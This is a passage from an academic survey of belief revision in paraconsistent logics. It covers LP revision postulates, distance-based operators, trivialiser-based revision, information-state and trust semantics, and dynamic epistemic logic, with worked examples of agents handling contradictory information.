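LP still has a K⊥, though it is much harder to reach. An agent believes every sentence only if she believes a contradiction about every basic sentence, so her one representative model assigns B to every sentence. That world is a model of any input, so every expansion is conclusive and leaves her beliefs unchanged. By LP2, no revision can get her out of K⊥ either, whereas AGM revision guarantees an escape. Losing that guarantee seems reasonable, given how confused she would have to be to reach K⊥ in LP.

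### A replacement for the consistency postulate

The original postulate requires a consistent result whenever the input is consistent. If "consistent" means having a model, this requirement is trivial in LP. If it means having a classical model, Schwind and colleagues consider the requirement both too strong and too weak.

LP2 is too strong for beliefs like p ∧ (¬p ∨ q), whose representative models are 11 and B0. Suppose an agent with these beliefs learns ¬q. B0 is a model of ¬q and 11 isn't, so the expansion is conclusive, and LP2 requires her to believe p, ¬p and ¬q. Her old beliefs and the input each had a classical model, but her new beliefs have none. If she had believed p ∧ q instead, the expansion would have been inconclusive, and she could have kept p and replaced q with ¬q.

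How plausible this seems depends on how she came by her beliefs. If she started with no opinions and learned first p and then "¬p or q", LP expansion would have left her with only 11, and she would respond to ¬q like the agent who believed p ∧ q. She would have B0 among her representative models only if she already took seriously that p might be both true and false, and then the conclusion is less odd.

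The original postulate is too weak because a single contradiction stops it from applying. An agent with ten basic sentences and a conflict over one of them should still keep the other nine free of contradiction. LP3 ensures this topic by topic. For a set X of basic sentences, a sentence or belief set is strongly X-consistent if none of its representative models gives B to a member of X.

- **LP3:** If K and p are both strongly X-consistent, then so is K * p.

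Schwind and colleagues call an LP revision operator strong if it also satisfies LP3, and they prove a second representation theorem for strong operators. The exact condition on the ordering is complicated, but a simpler one is sufficient. It requires that if K is strongly X-consistent, every world without a contradiction in X is at least as plausible as every world with one.

They also show that strong operators extend classical revision. For every classical operator that satisfies the postulates of Katsuno and Mendelzon, some strong LP operator gives the same results, up to classical equivalence, for all agents with consistent beliefs and for all inputs. As the example with B0 shows, this holds only if one first rewrites the agent's beliefs as a list of the classical worlds she considers possible, so that p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) becomes p ∧ q. These two formulas are equivalent in classical logic but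 not in LP.

### What a contradiction costs

The postulates leave the ordering open, as they do in AGM. Mukesh Dalal's well-known classical method supplies one by measuring the distance between two worlds as the number of basic sentences on which they differ. Under this method, an agent who learns p moves to the p-worlds nearest to one of her own.

In a three-valued logic, different changes in truth value can have different weights. Schwind and colleagues give a weight of 1 to changing a sentence from true to false, or back, and a weight of C to changing it from true or false to contradictory. The distance of a world from K is its distance from the nearest representative model of K.

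They prove that the distance assigned to turning a contradictory sentence back into a true or false one makes no difference to which p-worlds are nearest. Suppose a p-world has 1 where the nearest old world has B. By the fact about less classical worlds, changing that 1 to B gives another p-world, and this one is nearer to the old world. So the first p-world was never among the nearest.

Every operator of this kind satisfies LP1, LP2 and LP4 to LP6, and C alone determines how it behaves. In their opening example, the agent has gathered p, ¬p, q and r from many sources and learns ¬q. Her only representative model is B11. The input requires q to be 0 or B, and two worlds compete:

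| World | What changes | Cost | What she would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B01 | q becomes false | 1 | p, ¬p, ¬q, r |
| BB1 | q becomes contradictory | C | p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r |

If C is greater than 1, she moves to B01. If C is exactly 1, the worlds B01 and BB1 are equally near, but BB1 is less classical and adds nothing, so the result is the same. If C is below 1, q becomes contradictory too. For every value of C she keeps r and her conflict over p, whereas a classical revision would have forced her to resolve the conflict and might have made her give up r as well.

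A contradictory input is now harmless. Suppose Ana believes j and r, and a letter states j ∧ ¬j. In the nearest models, j is contradictory and r is true, so she now believes j, ¬j and r, for any positive C.

When C is below 1, making a true sentence contradictory is a smaller change than making it false, and still yields a model of the input. Every basic sentence therefore either keeps its old value or becomes B, so the agent never loses a belief. Schwind and colleagues call this property persistence. They prove that the operators with C below 1, which all give the same results, are the only ones in this family that have it. These operators are also the only ones in the family that violate LP3.

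If C is greater than the number of basic sentences, one new contradiction outweighs changing all of them from true to false or back. All values of C above this threshold again give the same operator. Its results are as classical as possible, so if K is free of contradictions and the input has a classical model, the revised beliefs are also free of contradictions.

Between the thresholds the agent trades one kind of change against the other. In another of their examples, she believes that twelve sentences are all false. The most classical models of the input are four worlds:

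| World | Sentences that become true | Sentences that become contradictory | Cost if C = 1 | Cost if C = 2 | Cost if C = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| w₂ | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| w₃ | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| w₄ | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

At C = 1 she considers w₁, w₂ and w₃ possible, at C = 2 she considers w₃ and w₄ possible, and at C = 13 only w₄. At C = ½ she would rather have contradictions than new truths, so she considers possible w₁ and versions of w₂ and w₃ that also contain five contradictions each.

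In the extended abstract, Schwind and colleagues describe an agent with a high C as reluctant to change and one with a low C as inclined to change. The full paper reverses these labels, which fits the persistence result, since the agent with the low C never gives anything up.

The good answer in the opening example comes from the distance, not the postulates. LP1 to LP6 would also let the agent rank 000 directly after her own world B11. On learning ¬q she would then believe ¬p, ¬q and ¬r, which loses r and settles the question of p for no reason. Schwind and colleagues objected to this behaviour in AGM. Their postulates allow the better result, which AGM's rule out, but don't require it.

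### Conflicts that news cannot settle

Schwind and colleagues argue that an agent can live with an inconsistency until she receives information that resolves it, but such information is hard to get under their operators. Suppose Ana believes m, ¬m and r, so that her representative model has m contradictory and r true. She now sees an excellent new map, which shows ¬m. Her model already satisfies ¬m, because m is both true and false there. Expanding by ¬m is therefore conclusive and changes nothing, so by LP2 revising by ¬m changes nothing either, however many such maps she sees.

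This holds for any sentence that mentions only m, since all such sentences have the value B in her world. With the distance-based operators it holds for every input, because a sentence that is contradictory in all her representative models stays contradictory forever, by the same argument that made the third cost irrelevant. Under other orderings a conflict can end, but only when another belief has to change, as when the agent who learned ¬q also dropped p. So the postulates let unrelated news settle whether m is true, but not news about m.

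Restall and Slaney's agent contracts by the negation of whatever she hears, so she gives up ¬m when she hears m again. An LP agent could do something similar if she could accept the sentence "m is not both true and false", but LP has no such sentence. Adding ∘m to the language would provide one, but it would also undermine the construction. Representative models can stand in for all the others only if no sentence holds where m is 1 and fails where m is B, as ∘m does.

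### An algebraic version

Carrara and colleagues also want the AGM postulates to hold in LP, but they leave expansion unchanged and alter the condition under which an agent must revise. In AGM, an agent who believes ¬p must give something up when she learns p. In LP, that conflict alone doesn't require her to do so, and Carrara and colleagues instead ask whether K contains a trivialiser of p, a belief that implies everything when joined with p.

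Two postulates change as a result. Vacuity now requires revision by p to equal K + p if K contains no trivialiser of p, and subexpansion likewise replaces its condition about negation with one about trivialisers. The consistency postulate requires the result to be non-trivial unless the input alone implies everything. In classical logic, a belief set contains a trivialiser of p exactly when it contains ¬p, and Carrara and colleagues prove that the new postulates are then equivalent to the old ones. Their operations may return several belief sets, each an acceptable outcome.

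Their operator works in three steps:

1. Find the trivialisers of p in K.
2. For each of them, take the largest closed subsets of K that do not contain it. Of all these subsets, keep the ones that contain no trivialiser of p at all.
3. Add p to each subset that remains.

They prove that the second step leaves something unless p implies everything by itself, and that the operator satisfies all eight generalised postulates. It is also the most retentive such operator, in that any outcome of another operator satisfying the postulates is contained in one of this operator's outcomes.

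However, the operator never removes anything when applied to ordinary sentences. In the world that gives B to every basic sentence, K and p are both at least true, so K has no trivialisers unless it is already trivial or p is a constant for falsity, which their language includes. Revision is then expansion, as in the literal translation. Carrara and colleagues acknowledge this and take it as a reason to apply the theory to algebras of propositions, called Kleene lattices, instead of sentences. One can picture a proposition in such an algebra as an assignment of one of LP's three values to each world in some collection, which need not include every three-valued world. If the collection leaves out the worlds where q is both true and false, then q and ¬q exclude each other, and a belief in q is a trivialiser of ¬q.

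The opening example shows what difference this makes. The agent believes p, ¬p, q and r, and learns ¬q.

| Account | Result |
|---|---|
| AGM | ¬q and a settled or open view on p, with r possibly lost |
| Schwind and colleagues, C at least 1 | p, ¬p, ¬q, r |
| Schwind and colleagues, C below 1 | p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r |
| Carrara and colleagues, any sentence can be both | p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r |
| Carrara and colleagues, q cannot be both | p, ¬p, ¬q, r, ¬r |
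| Carrara and colleagues, neither q nor r can be both | p, ¬p, ¬q, and either r or ¬r |

The new contradiction about r arises because the operator keeps too much. Since the agent believed q, she also believed "¬r or q". The operator removes q but keeps this disjunction, so once she accepts ¬q, which now excludes q, she has to accept ¬r. Classical maxichoice revision also keeps too much, and it forces the agent to have an opinion on every question. Carrara and colleagues show that their operator avoids this in some cases, but not when the agent believed ¬p and p cannot be both true and false. Their postulates would also allow an operator that keeps less and returns p, ¬p, ¬q and r.

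### What becomes of the Levi identity

Carrara and colleagues find that in LP the Levi identity can lead to triviality from a harmless starting point. Let s be "a single law governs the museum's opening hours" and l be "the museum must close on Sundays". Suppose l can be both true and false if two laws apply, but not if s is true. Ana believes s, then learns that the museum both must and need not close on Sundays (l ∧ ¬l).

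Following the Levi identity, she first contracts by the negation of l ∧ ¬l. That negation is equivalent to "l or not l", a logical truth in LP, so she removes nothing. Then she adds l ∧ ¬l to s and believes everything. Her mistake was to contract by the negation of the input, when the belief that conflicted with the input was s.

The Levi identity can be repaired by removing the trivialisers of the input and then adding the input. Ana gives up s and believes l, ¬l and ¬s. Carrara and colleagues prove that their operator has this form, and conjecture that every suitable revision has it in other logics too. They also show that if K contains ¬p and ¬p is not a logical truth, the Levi identity with maxichoice contraction gives the same outcomes as their operator if and only if p cannot be both true and false.

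The Harper identity, which defines contraction by p in terms of revision by ¬p, works less well in LP. Contraction is meant to remove p, but accepting ¬p may not do so. Carrara and colleagues conclude that Levi's idea still works outside classical logic, while Harper's depends on the principle of non-contradiction.

### Do the two accounts agree?

Both groups claim to have carried AGM over to LP, but for ordinary sentences no operator can satisfy both lists of postulates. Ana's belief that it is not Sunday or the museum is closed is enough to prove this. When she learns that it is Sunday, K has no trivialiser of the input, so Carrara and colleagues require K + p, which doesn't include the belief that the museum is closed. LP2 requires K ⊕ p, so she must believe that the museum is closed. This violates Carrara and colleagues' inclusion postulate, because that belief doesn't follow in LP from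 her old beliefs and the input.

The disagreement is over how to treat the world where everything is both true and false. Schwind and colleagues keep this world but let the agent ignore it until something forces her to consider it, so she looks for an alternative as soon as none of her most classical worlds fits the new information. For Carrara and colleagues, she needs to revise only when she would otherwise believe everything, which can happen only if the algebra excludes that world in advance.

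The first policy better matches what people do when a map contradicts their beliefs. They change their minds about the village even when there is no threat of triviality. This policy also does not require deciding in advance which propositions can be contradictory. The second is more faithful to LP as a theory of what follows from what, and this faithfulness makes it weak on plain sentences.

The two accounts give similar, unwelcome results for conflicts that already exist. Under Carrara and colleagues' postulates too, an agent who believes m and ¬m and hears ¬m again keeps both, unless m by itself excludes ¬m. But their account does include a contraction operation. If Ana believes m, accepts ¬m and finds that she still believes m, she can contract by m as a separate step. They prove that ¬m survives the contraction. As in the logics with marks, adding ¬m to a belief set that lacks m cannot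 bring m back, so the largest subsets without m all contain ¬m. The theory does not cover what prompts Ana to contract, just as Mares's agent had to decide for herself when to reject a belief.

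## Can a model track pieces of information instead of one belief set?

In the three-valued logic LP, an agent who believes both m and ¬m keeps believing both, no matter how often she hears either one. A model can instead allow contradictions in her information but keep them out of her beliefs. Brewka's agent did something like this with a list of sentences. *Belief Revision Based on Information States* (Bozdağ 2025) does it with bodies of information, using a semantics that first appeared in 2021. New information changes the structure of these bodies, and that structure determines the agent's beliefs.

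### Information states and their parts

An information state is a body of information that may be incomplete or contradictory. It contains some basic sentences and some negations of basic sentences. A model has finitely many states and relates them in four ways:

- Fusion combines two states into one that contains at least everything in both. Some pairs have no fusion. A state t is part of s if fusing t with s just gives s.
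- Some pairs of states are incompatible. If one state contains m and another contains ¬m, they are incompatible, and so are any larger states that include them. A state that contains both m and ¬m is incompatible with itself.
- Every state s has a largest state compatible with it, written s*.
- A preference ordering ranks groups of states, with ties allowed.

A state supports "q and r" if it supports both, and "q or r" if it supports at least one of them. It supports ¬q if it is incompatible with every state that supports q.

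If s is the agent's total information, her beliefs come from its parts:

1. List the parts of s, including s itself.
2. Form the largest groups of parts in which no state is incompatible with itself or with another member.
3. Keep the groups that rank highest in her preferences.
4. She believes a sentence if each of these groups contains a state that supports it.

This resembles partial meet contraction, with states in place of sentences. In an example from Bozdağ, someone has stolen a valuable book from a private library, and an investigator wants to know who had a key.

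| State | Butler has a key | There are only two keys | Maid has a key | Gardener has a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | – | – |
| Shared | yes | yes | – | – |
| Maid | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gardener | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mixed | yes | yes | yes and no | yes and no |
| Full | yes and no | yes and no | yes and no | yes and no |

Each state is part of all the states below it in the table, except that Maid is not part of Gardener. Suppose the investigator's total information is Mixed and she has no preferences between groups. Mixed is incompatible with itself, and Maid is incompatible with Gardener. That leaves two groups, {Empty, Shared, Maid} and {Empty, Shared, Gardener}. She believes that the butler has a key, that there are only two keys, and that exactly one of the maid and the gardener has the other, but she has no opinion on which one does.

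If her total information were Full, the groups would be the same, and so would her beliefs, whereas an AGM agent who accepted all of Full would believe every sentence. If no part of an agent's information is consistent, the only group is the empty one, and she believes nothing.

The division into parts also affects what an agent gives up. Suppose two agents have the information that Alice and Bob went to a party. The first holds it as two smaller states, and the second as one state with no parts. When both learn that Alice did not go, the first still believes that Bob went, but the second no longer does. Delgrande and Jin drew the same distinction between the set {a, b} and the sentence a ∧ b.

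Similarly, suppose Ana's only information about the Sunday bus comes from a letter that contradicts itself about Massaguassú. If the letter is a single state, she does not believe what it says about the bus until a consistent letter repeats it. Bozdağ defends this with the example of a reader who distrusts a newspaper so much that she rejects even its plausible reports.

### Which AGM principles fail

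To revise by p, the agent takes a smallest state that supports p and fuses it with her current information. She then ranks groups that contain a state supporting p ahead of groups that don't. If there are several smallest states, there are several permissible outcomes. If none of these states can be fused with her information, she cannot revise by p.

Success fails when the input is a contradiction. Suppose the investigator's information is Maid, and she revises by "the maid has a key and does not have a key". She moves to Mixed, the smallest state that supports this input. But no consistent group contains a state that supports a contradiction, so she doesn't believe the input. She stops believing that the maid has a key, and keeps her beliefs about the butler and the number of keys.

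Vacuity fails too. Suppose her information is again Maid, with no preferences, and she revises by "the maid or the gardener has a key", which she already believes. Maid and Gardener are both smallest states that support this sentence. Nothing changes if she uses Maid, but if she uses Gardener, she ends up in Mixed and loses her belief about the maid. It seems wrong that hearing a consequence of a belief could make someone lose that belief.

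Extensionality fails because revision depends on which states the model contains. An investigator who starts with no information moves to Shared if she revises by "the butler has a key or he does not", but to Maid or to Gardener if she revises by "the gardener has a key or does not". Bozdağ's theory is deliberately hyperintensional, meaning that it distinguishes logically equivalent sentences. But in this example, revising by the tautology about the butler also leads her to believe that he has a key, since the model has no consistent state in which he lacks one. The same happens in Bozdağ's own counterexample to extensionality, where an agent revises by "p or not p" and comes to believe p.

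Beliefs need not be closed under conjunction or under believed conditionals either. Suppose one friend tells Ana that Pedro owns a boat and another tells her that the bus runs on Sundays, but every state that combines the two reports also contains a contradiction about the museum. The two reports are compatible, so they belong to the same group, and Ana believes each one. But no state in the group supports both, so she doesn't believe their conjunction.

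This can happen only when the agent's total information is inconsistent; otherwise, she believes exactly what it supports. Bozdağ acknowledges a drawback of this. A state supports a disjunction only by supporting one of its parts, so someone with consistent information can't believe that Alice or Bob went to the party without believing that a particular one of them went. This restriction doesn't cover sentences that contain conditionals.

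The preface paradox raises the same difficulty. A state s supports the negation of a sentence exactly when s* does not support that sentence. If s supports the negation of "q and r", then s* fails to support q or fails to support r, so s supports ¬q or s supports ¬r. A state that supports "not everything in this book is true" therefore supports the negation of some particular statement in the book, but Makinson's author has no information against any particular statement.

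Bozdağ lists axioms and rules for the system and argues that they are sound, but leaves a complete axiomatisation and an account of contraction for later work.

### Fragmented belief

Robert Stalnaker treats beliefs as dispositions that explain how people act. On his view, a person can be in several belief states at once, each of which guides her in a different kind of situation. Each state is consistent and closed under consequence, but her beliefs taken together need not be. On this account, she can learn from deduction because it brings separate states together.

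Lewis described his mistaken beliefs about Princeton in the same way. One fragment of his beliefs included the direction of Nassau Street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Since no fragment contained all three beliefs, he did not end up believing everything. He thought that a person who notices such a conflict should repair it.

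Bozdağ represents fragments by adding a more permissive kind of belief. An agent believes a sentence in this sense if at least one of the best groups contains a state that supports it. The investigator believes both that the maid has a key and that the maid does not, but doesn't believe the contradiction itself, because no group supports it. Of two further operators, one expresses that two beliefs occur together in some group, and the other that they never do.

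The match with Stalnaker and Lewis is imperfect. They assume that a person reasons perfectly within each fragment, but Ana doesn't combine her beliefs about the boat and the bus, even though they belong to one group. An earlier model by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern is a closer match on this point. It gives the agent several sets of possible worlds, and she believes whatever is true in every world of at least one set.

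Bozdağ's consistency test also compares states only in pairs. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs are compatible, so if each belief is in a separate state, all three can end up in one group. The theory would then treat Lewis's standard example of fragmentation as a single fragment. The model does not connect fragments with situations either, so it cannot explain why one belief guides a person on the street and another guides her at the station.

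### Belief from trusted sources

A 2024 paper by Punčochář, Bozdağ, Bílková and Ferguson, which the dissertation reprints in part, adds trust to information states. Any two states now have both a fusion and a common content. A state supports "q or r" if it is the common content of a state that supports q and a state that supports r. It can therefore support the disjunction without supporting either part, which removes the unwelcome result about Alice and Bob.

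The model also specifies which parts of a state are trusted sources. Every trusted source must be consistent, and any part of a trusted source is trusted too. The only exception to consistency is the trivial state, which supports every sentence. Two operators then describe what the agent can make of her information:

- She has evidence for p if some trusted source supports p.
- She safely believes p if, however her information grows, every trusted source is part of a trusted source that supports p.

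In finite models, the second condition means that every largest trusted source supports p, now and after any growth of her information.

In the paper's example, Jane is not answering her phone. Kate says she is at home or in the library, Alan says she is not at home, and Shawn says she is in the gym. All three are trustworthy, but Kate's and Shawn's reports are incompatible. The largest trusted sources are therefore Kate's report combined with Alan's, and Shawn's combined with Alan's.

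| Sentence | Evidence for it | Safely believed |
|---|---|---|
| Jane is not at home | Yes | Yes, if further information leaves this unchanged |
| Jane is in the library | Yes | No |
| Jane is in the gym | Yes | No |
| Jane is in the library and in the gym | No | No |

An agent can have evidence for each of two sentences without having evidence for their conjunction, but an agent who safely believes both also safely believes their conjunction. The published paper proves that its axioms are complete and that any sentence that fails in some model also fails in a finite one.

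Explosion still occurs in some cases. Safe belief is defined by a condition on trusted sources, which holds automatically if there are none. An agent who trusts no source, and never would unless she reached the trivial state, therefore safely believes every sentence. Explosion also occurs with a conditional version of safe belief, where an agent believes q given p if every trusted source that supports p is part of one that supports q. Outside the trivial state, no trusted source supports a contradiction, so given a contradiction she believes everything, as she does after an AGM revision by ⊥.

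Safe beliefs also never change, because they must survive any growth of information. The theory describes which beliefs an agent could keep permanently and leaves revision to future work.

### Changing models of possible worlds

The structure that changes can also consist of possible worlds, as it does in dynamic epistemic logic. Girard and Tanaka rank LP's three-valued worlds by plausibility. The agent believes p if p is at least true in all the most plausible worlds. They define two ways to revise by p:

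- Radical revision deletes every world in which p is only false.
- Moderate revision is a three-valued version of lexicographic revision, so it keeps all the worlds but puts those in which p is at least true first.

Suppose Ana considers three worlds, in which m is true, false, and both true and false, and ranks them in that order. When she sees the map (¬m), both operations put the world where m is only false first. She gives up m, which expansion alone would never make her do. If she had ranked the world where m is both true and false ahead of the one where it is only false, she would now believe m and ¬m.

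If Ana already believes both m and ¬m, another map again changes nothing. But Girard and Tanaka add a conditional to LP that lets her give up m. "If p then q" has the value of q when p is true, including when p is also false, and is true otherwise. Ana can revise by "if m, then the moon is made of glass". This is false in worlds where m is both true and false and the moon is simply not made of glass, but true where m is only false. Afterwards she believes only ¬m.

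The conditional was introduced because LP cannot express the first of the laws that logicians usually use to axiomatise a dynamic logic. These laws turn every sentence about the result of a revision into one that doesn't mention revision. For basic sentences p and q, if p is at least true and q is at least true after radical revision by p, then q is already at least true. To express the law, LP would therefore need a connective that lets an agent infer q from p and the sentence connecting p to q, but the only such connectives it can define are trivial. With the new conditional, "after radical revision by p, q" is equivalent to "if p then q".

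Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, start from LFI1, which extends LP with an operator for "p is inconsistent". This operator can define the consistency mark ∘. They use action models to describe learning. An action model lists the events that may be happening, the condition under which each can occur, and the events each agent cannot tell apart. Updating pairs each world with the events that can occur in it.

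In one example, Cath tells Anne that she holds the clubs card, and then that she doesn't. Anne starts with three worlds: one where "Cath holds clubs" is only true, one where it is only false, and one where it is both. The first announcement deletes the world where it is only false, and the second deletes the world where it is only true. Anne is left with the world where it is both, and knows that her information conflicts. In classical public announcement logic, the two announcements would delete every world. Action models also cover private messages. If Cath whispers to Bill whether her announcement was reliable, Bill learns whether there is a conflict, and Anne learns only that he knows.

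Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch prove four things about this logic, and about an extension in which events can also change the facts:

- Their axioms are sound.
- Whatever follows from a set of premises is derivable from them.
- Whatever follows from an infinite set of premises follows from finitely many of them.
- There is a procedure that decides whether a sentence is valid.

The proofs translate every sentence about updates into one that does not mention updates. Ordinary equivalence is too weak for this, because in LFI1, as in many logics with marks, equivalent sentences can have negations that are not equivalent. The laws therefore require both sides to have the same value, out of the three possible.

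Cath resolves the conflict by showing her card, which is spades. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch model this as a change of fact that makes "Cath holds clubs" only false (not also true) in the remaining world. They need a change of fact because Anne has already deleted the world in which the sentence was only false. Announcing that Cath doesn't hold clubs, and marking this as consistent, would delete Anne's last world too. But the card never changed, and Anne only found out what it was. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch defend the description by treating the reports that reach Anne as part of the changing world. They mention ranking worlds by plausibility as an alternative but leave it for later. Moderate revision already ranks worlds this way, and because it deletes none, the agent can return to any of them.

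### What the models take as given

Most of these systems have no counterpart to AGM's representation theorems. Those theorems derive the ordering behind an agent's responses from postulates about the responses, so a critic can dispute the postulates one at a time. A completeness theorem for a dynamic logic establishes which sentences hold in every model of a given kind. It doesn't show that someone who accepts certain principles of revision must revise by the logic's method. For example, rejecting vacuity isn't in itself a reason to use information states.

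The models also assume relations that largely determine their results. Bozdağ's model assumes a division of the agent's information into states and a preference ordering. Punčochář and colleagues assume a relation of trust, and explicitly offer no method for separating good sources from bad ones. AGM also leaves its ordering to the agent, but one can work it out from how she revises. None of these works shows how to reconstruct trust or incompatibility from an agent's responses.

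Trust is also too rigid in the 2024 model. A source is either trusted or not, so Ana can't trust the map more than the atlas, although the authors suggest adding such comparisons. A trusted source also remains trusted in every state that adds information to the current one, so Ana must go on trusting the map even if she learns that its printer invented half of its villages. Levi's agent could at least respond to a contradiction by deciding that the map was unreliable.
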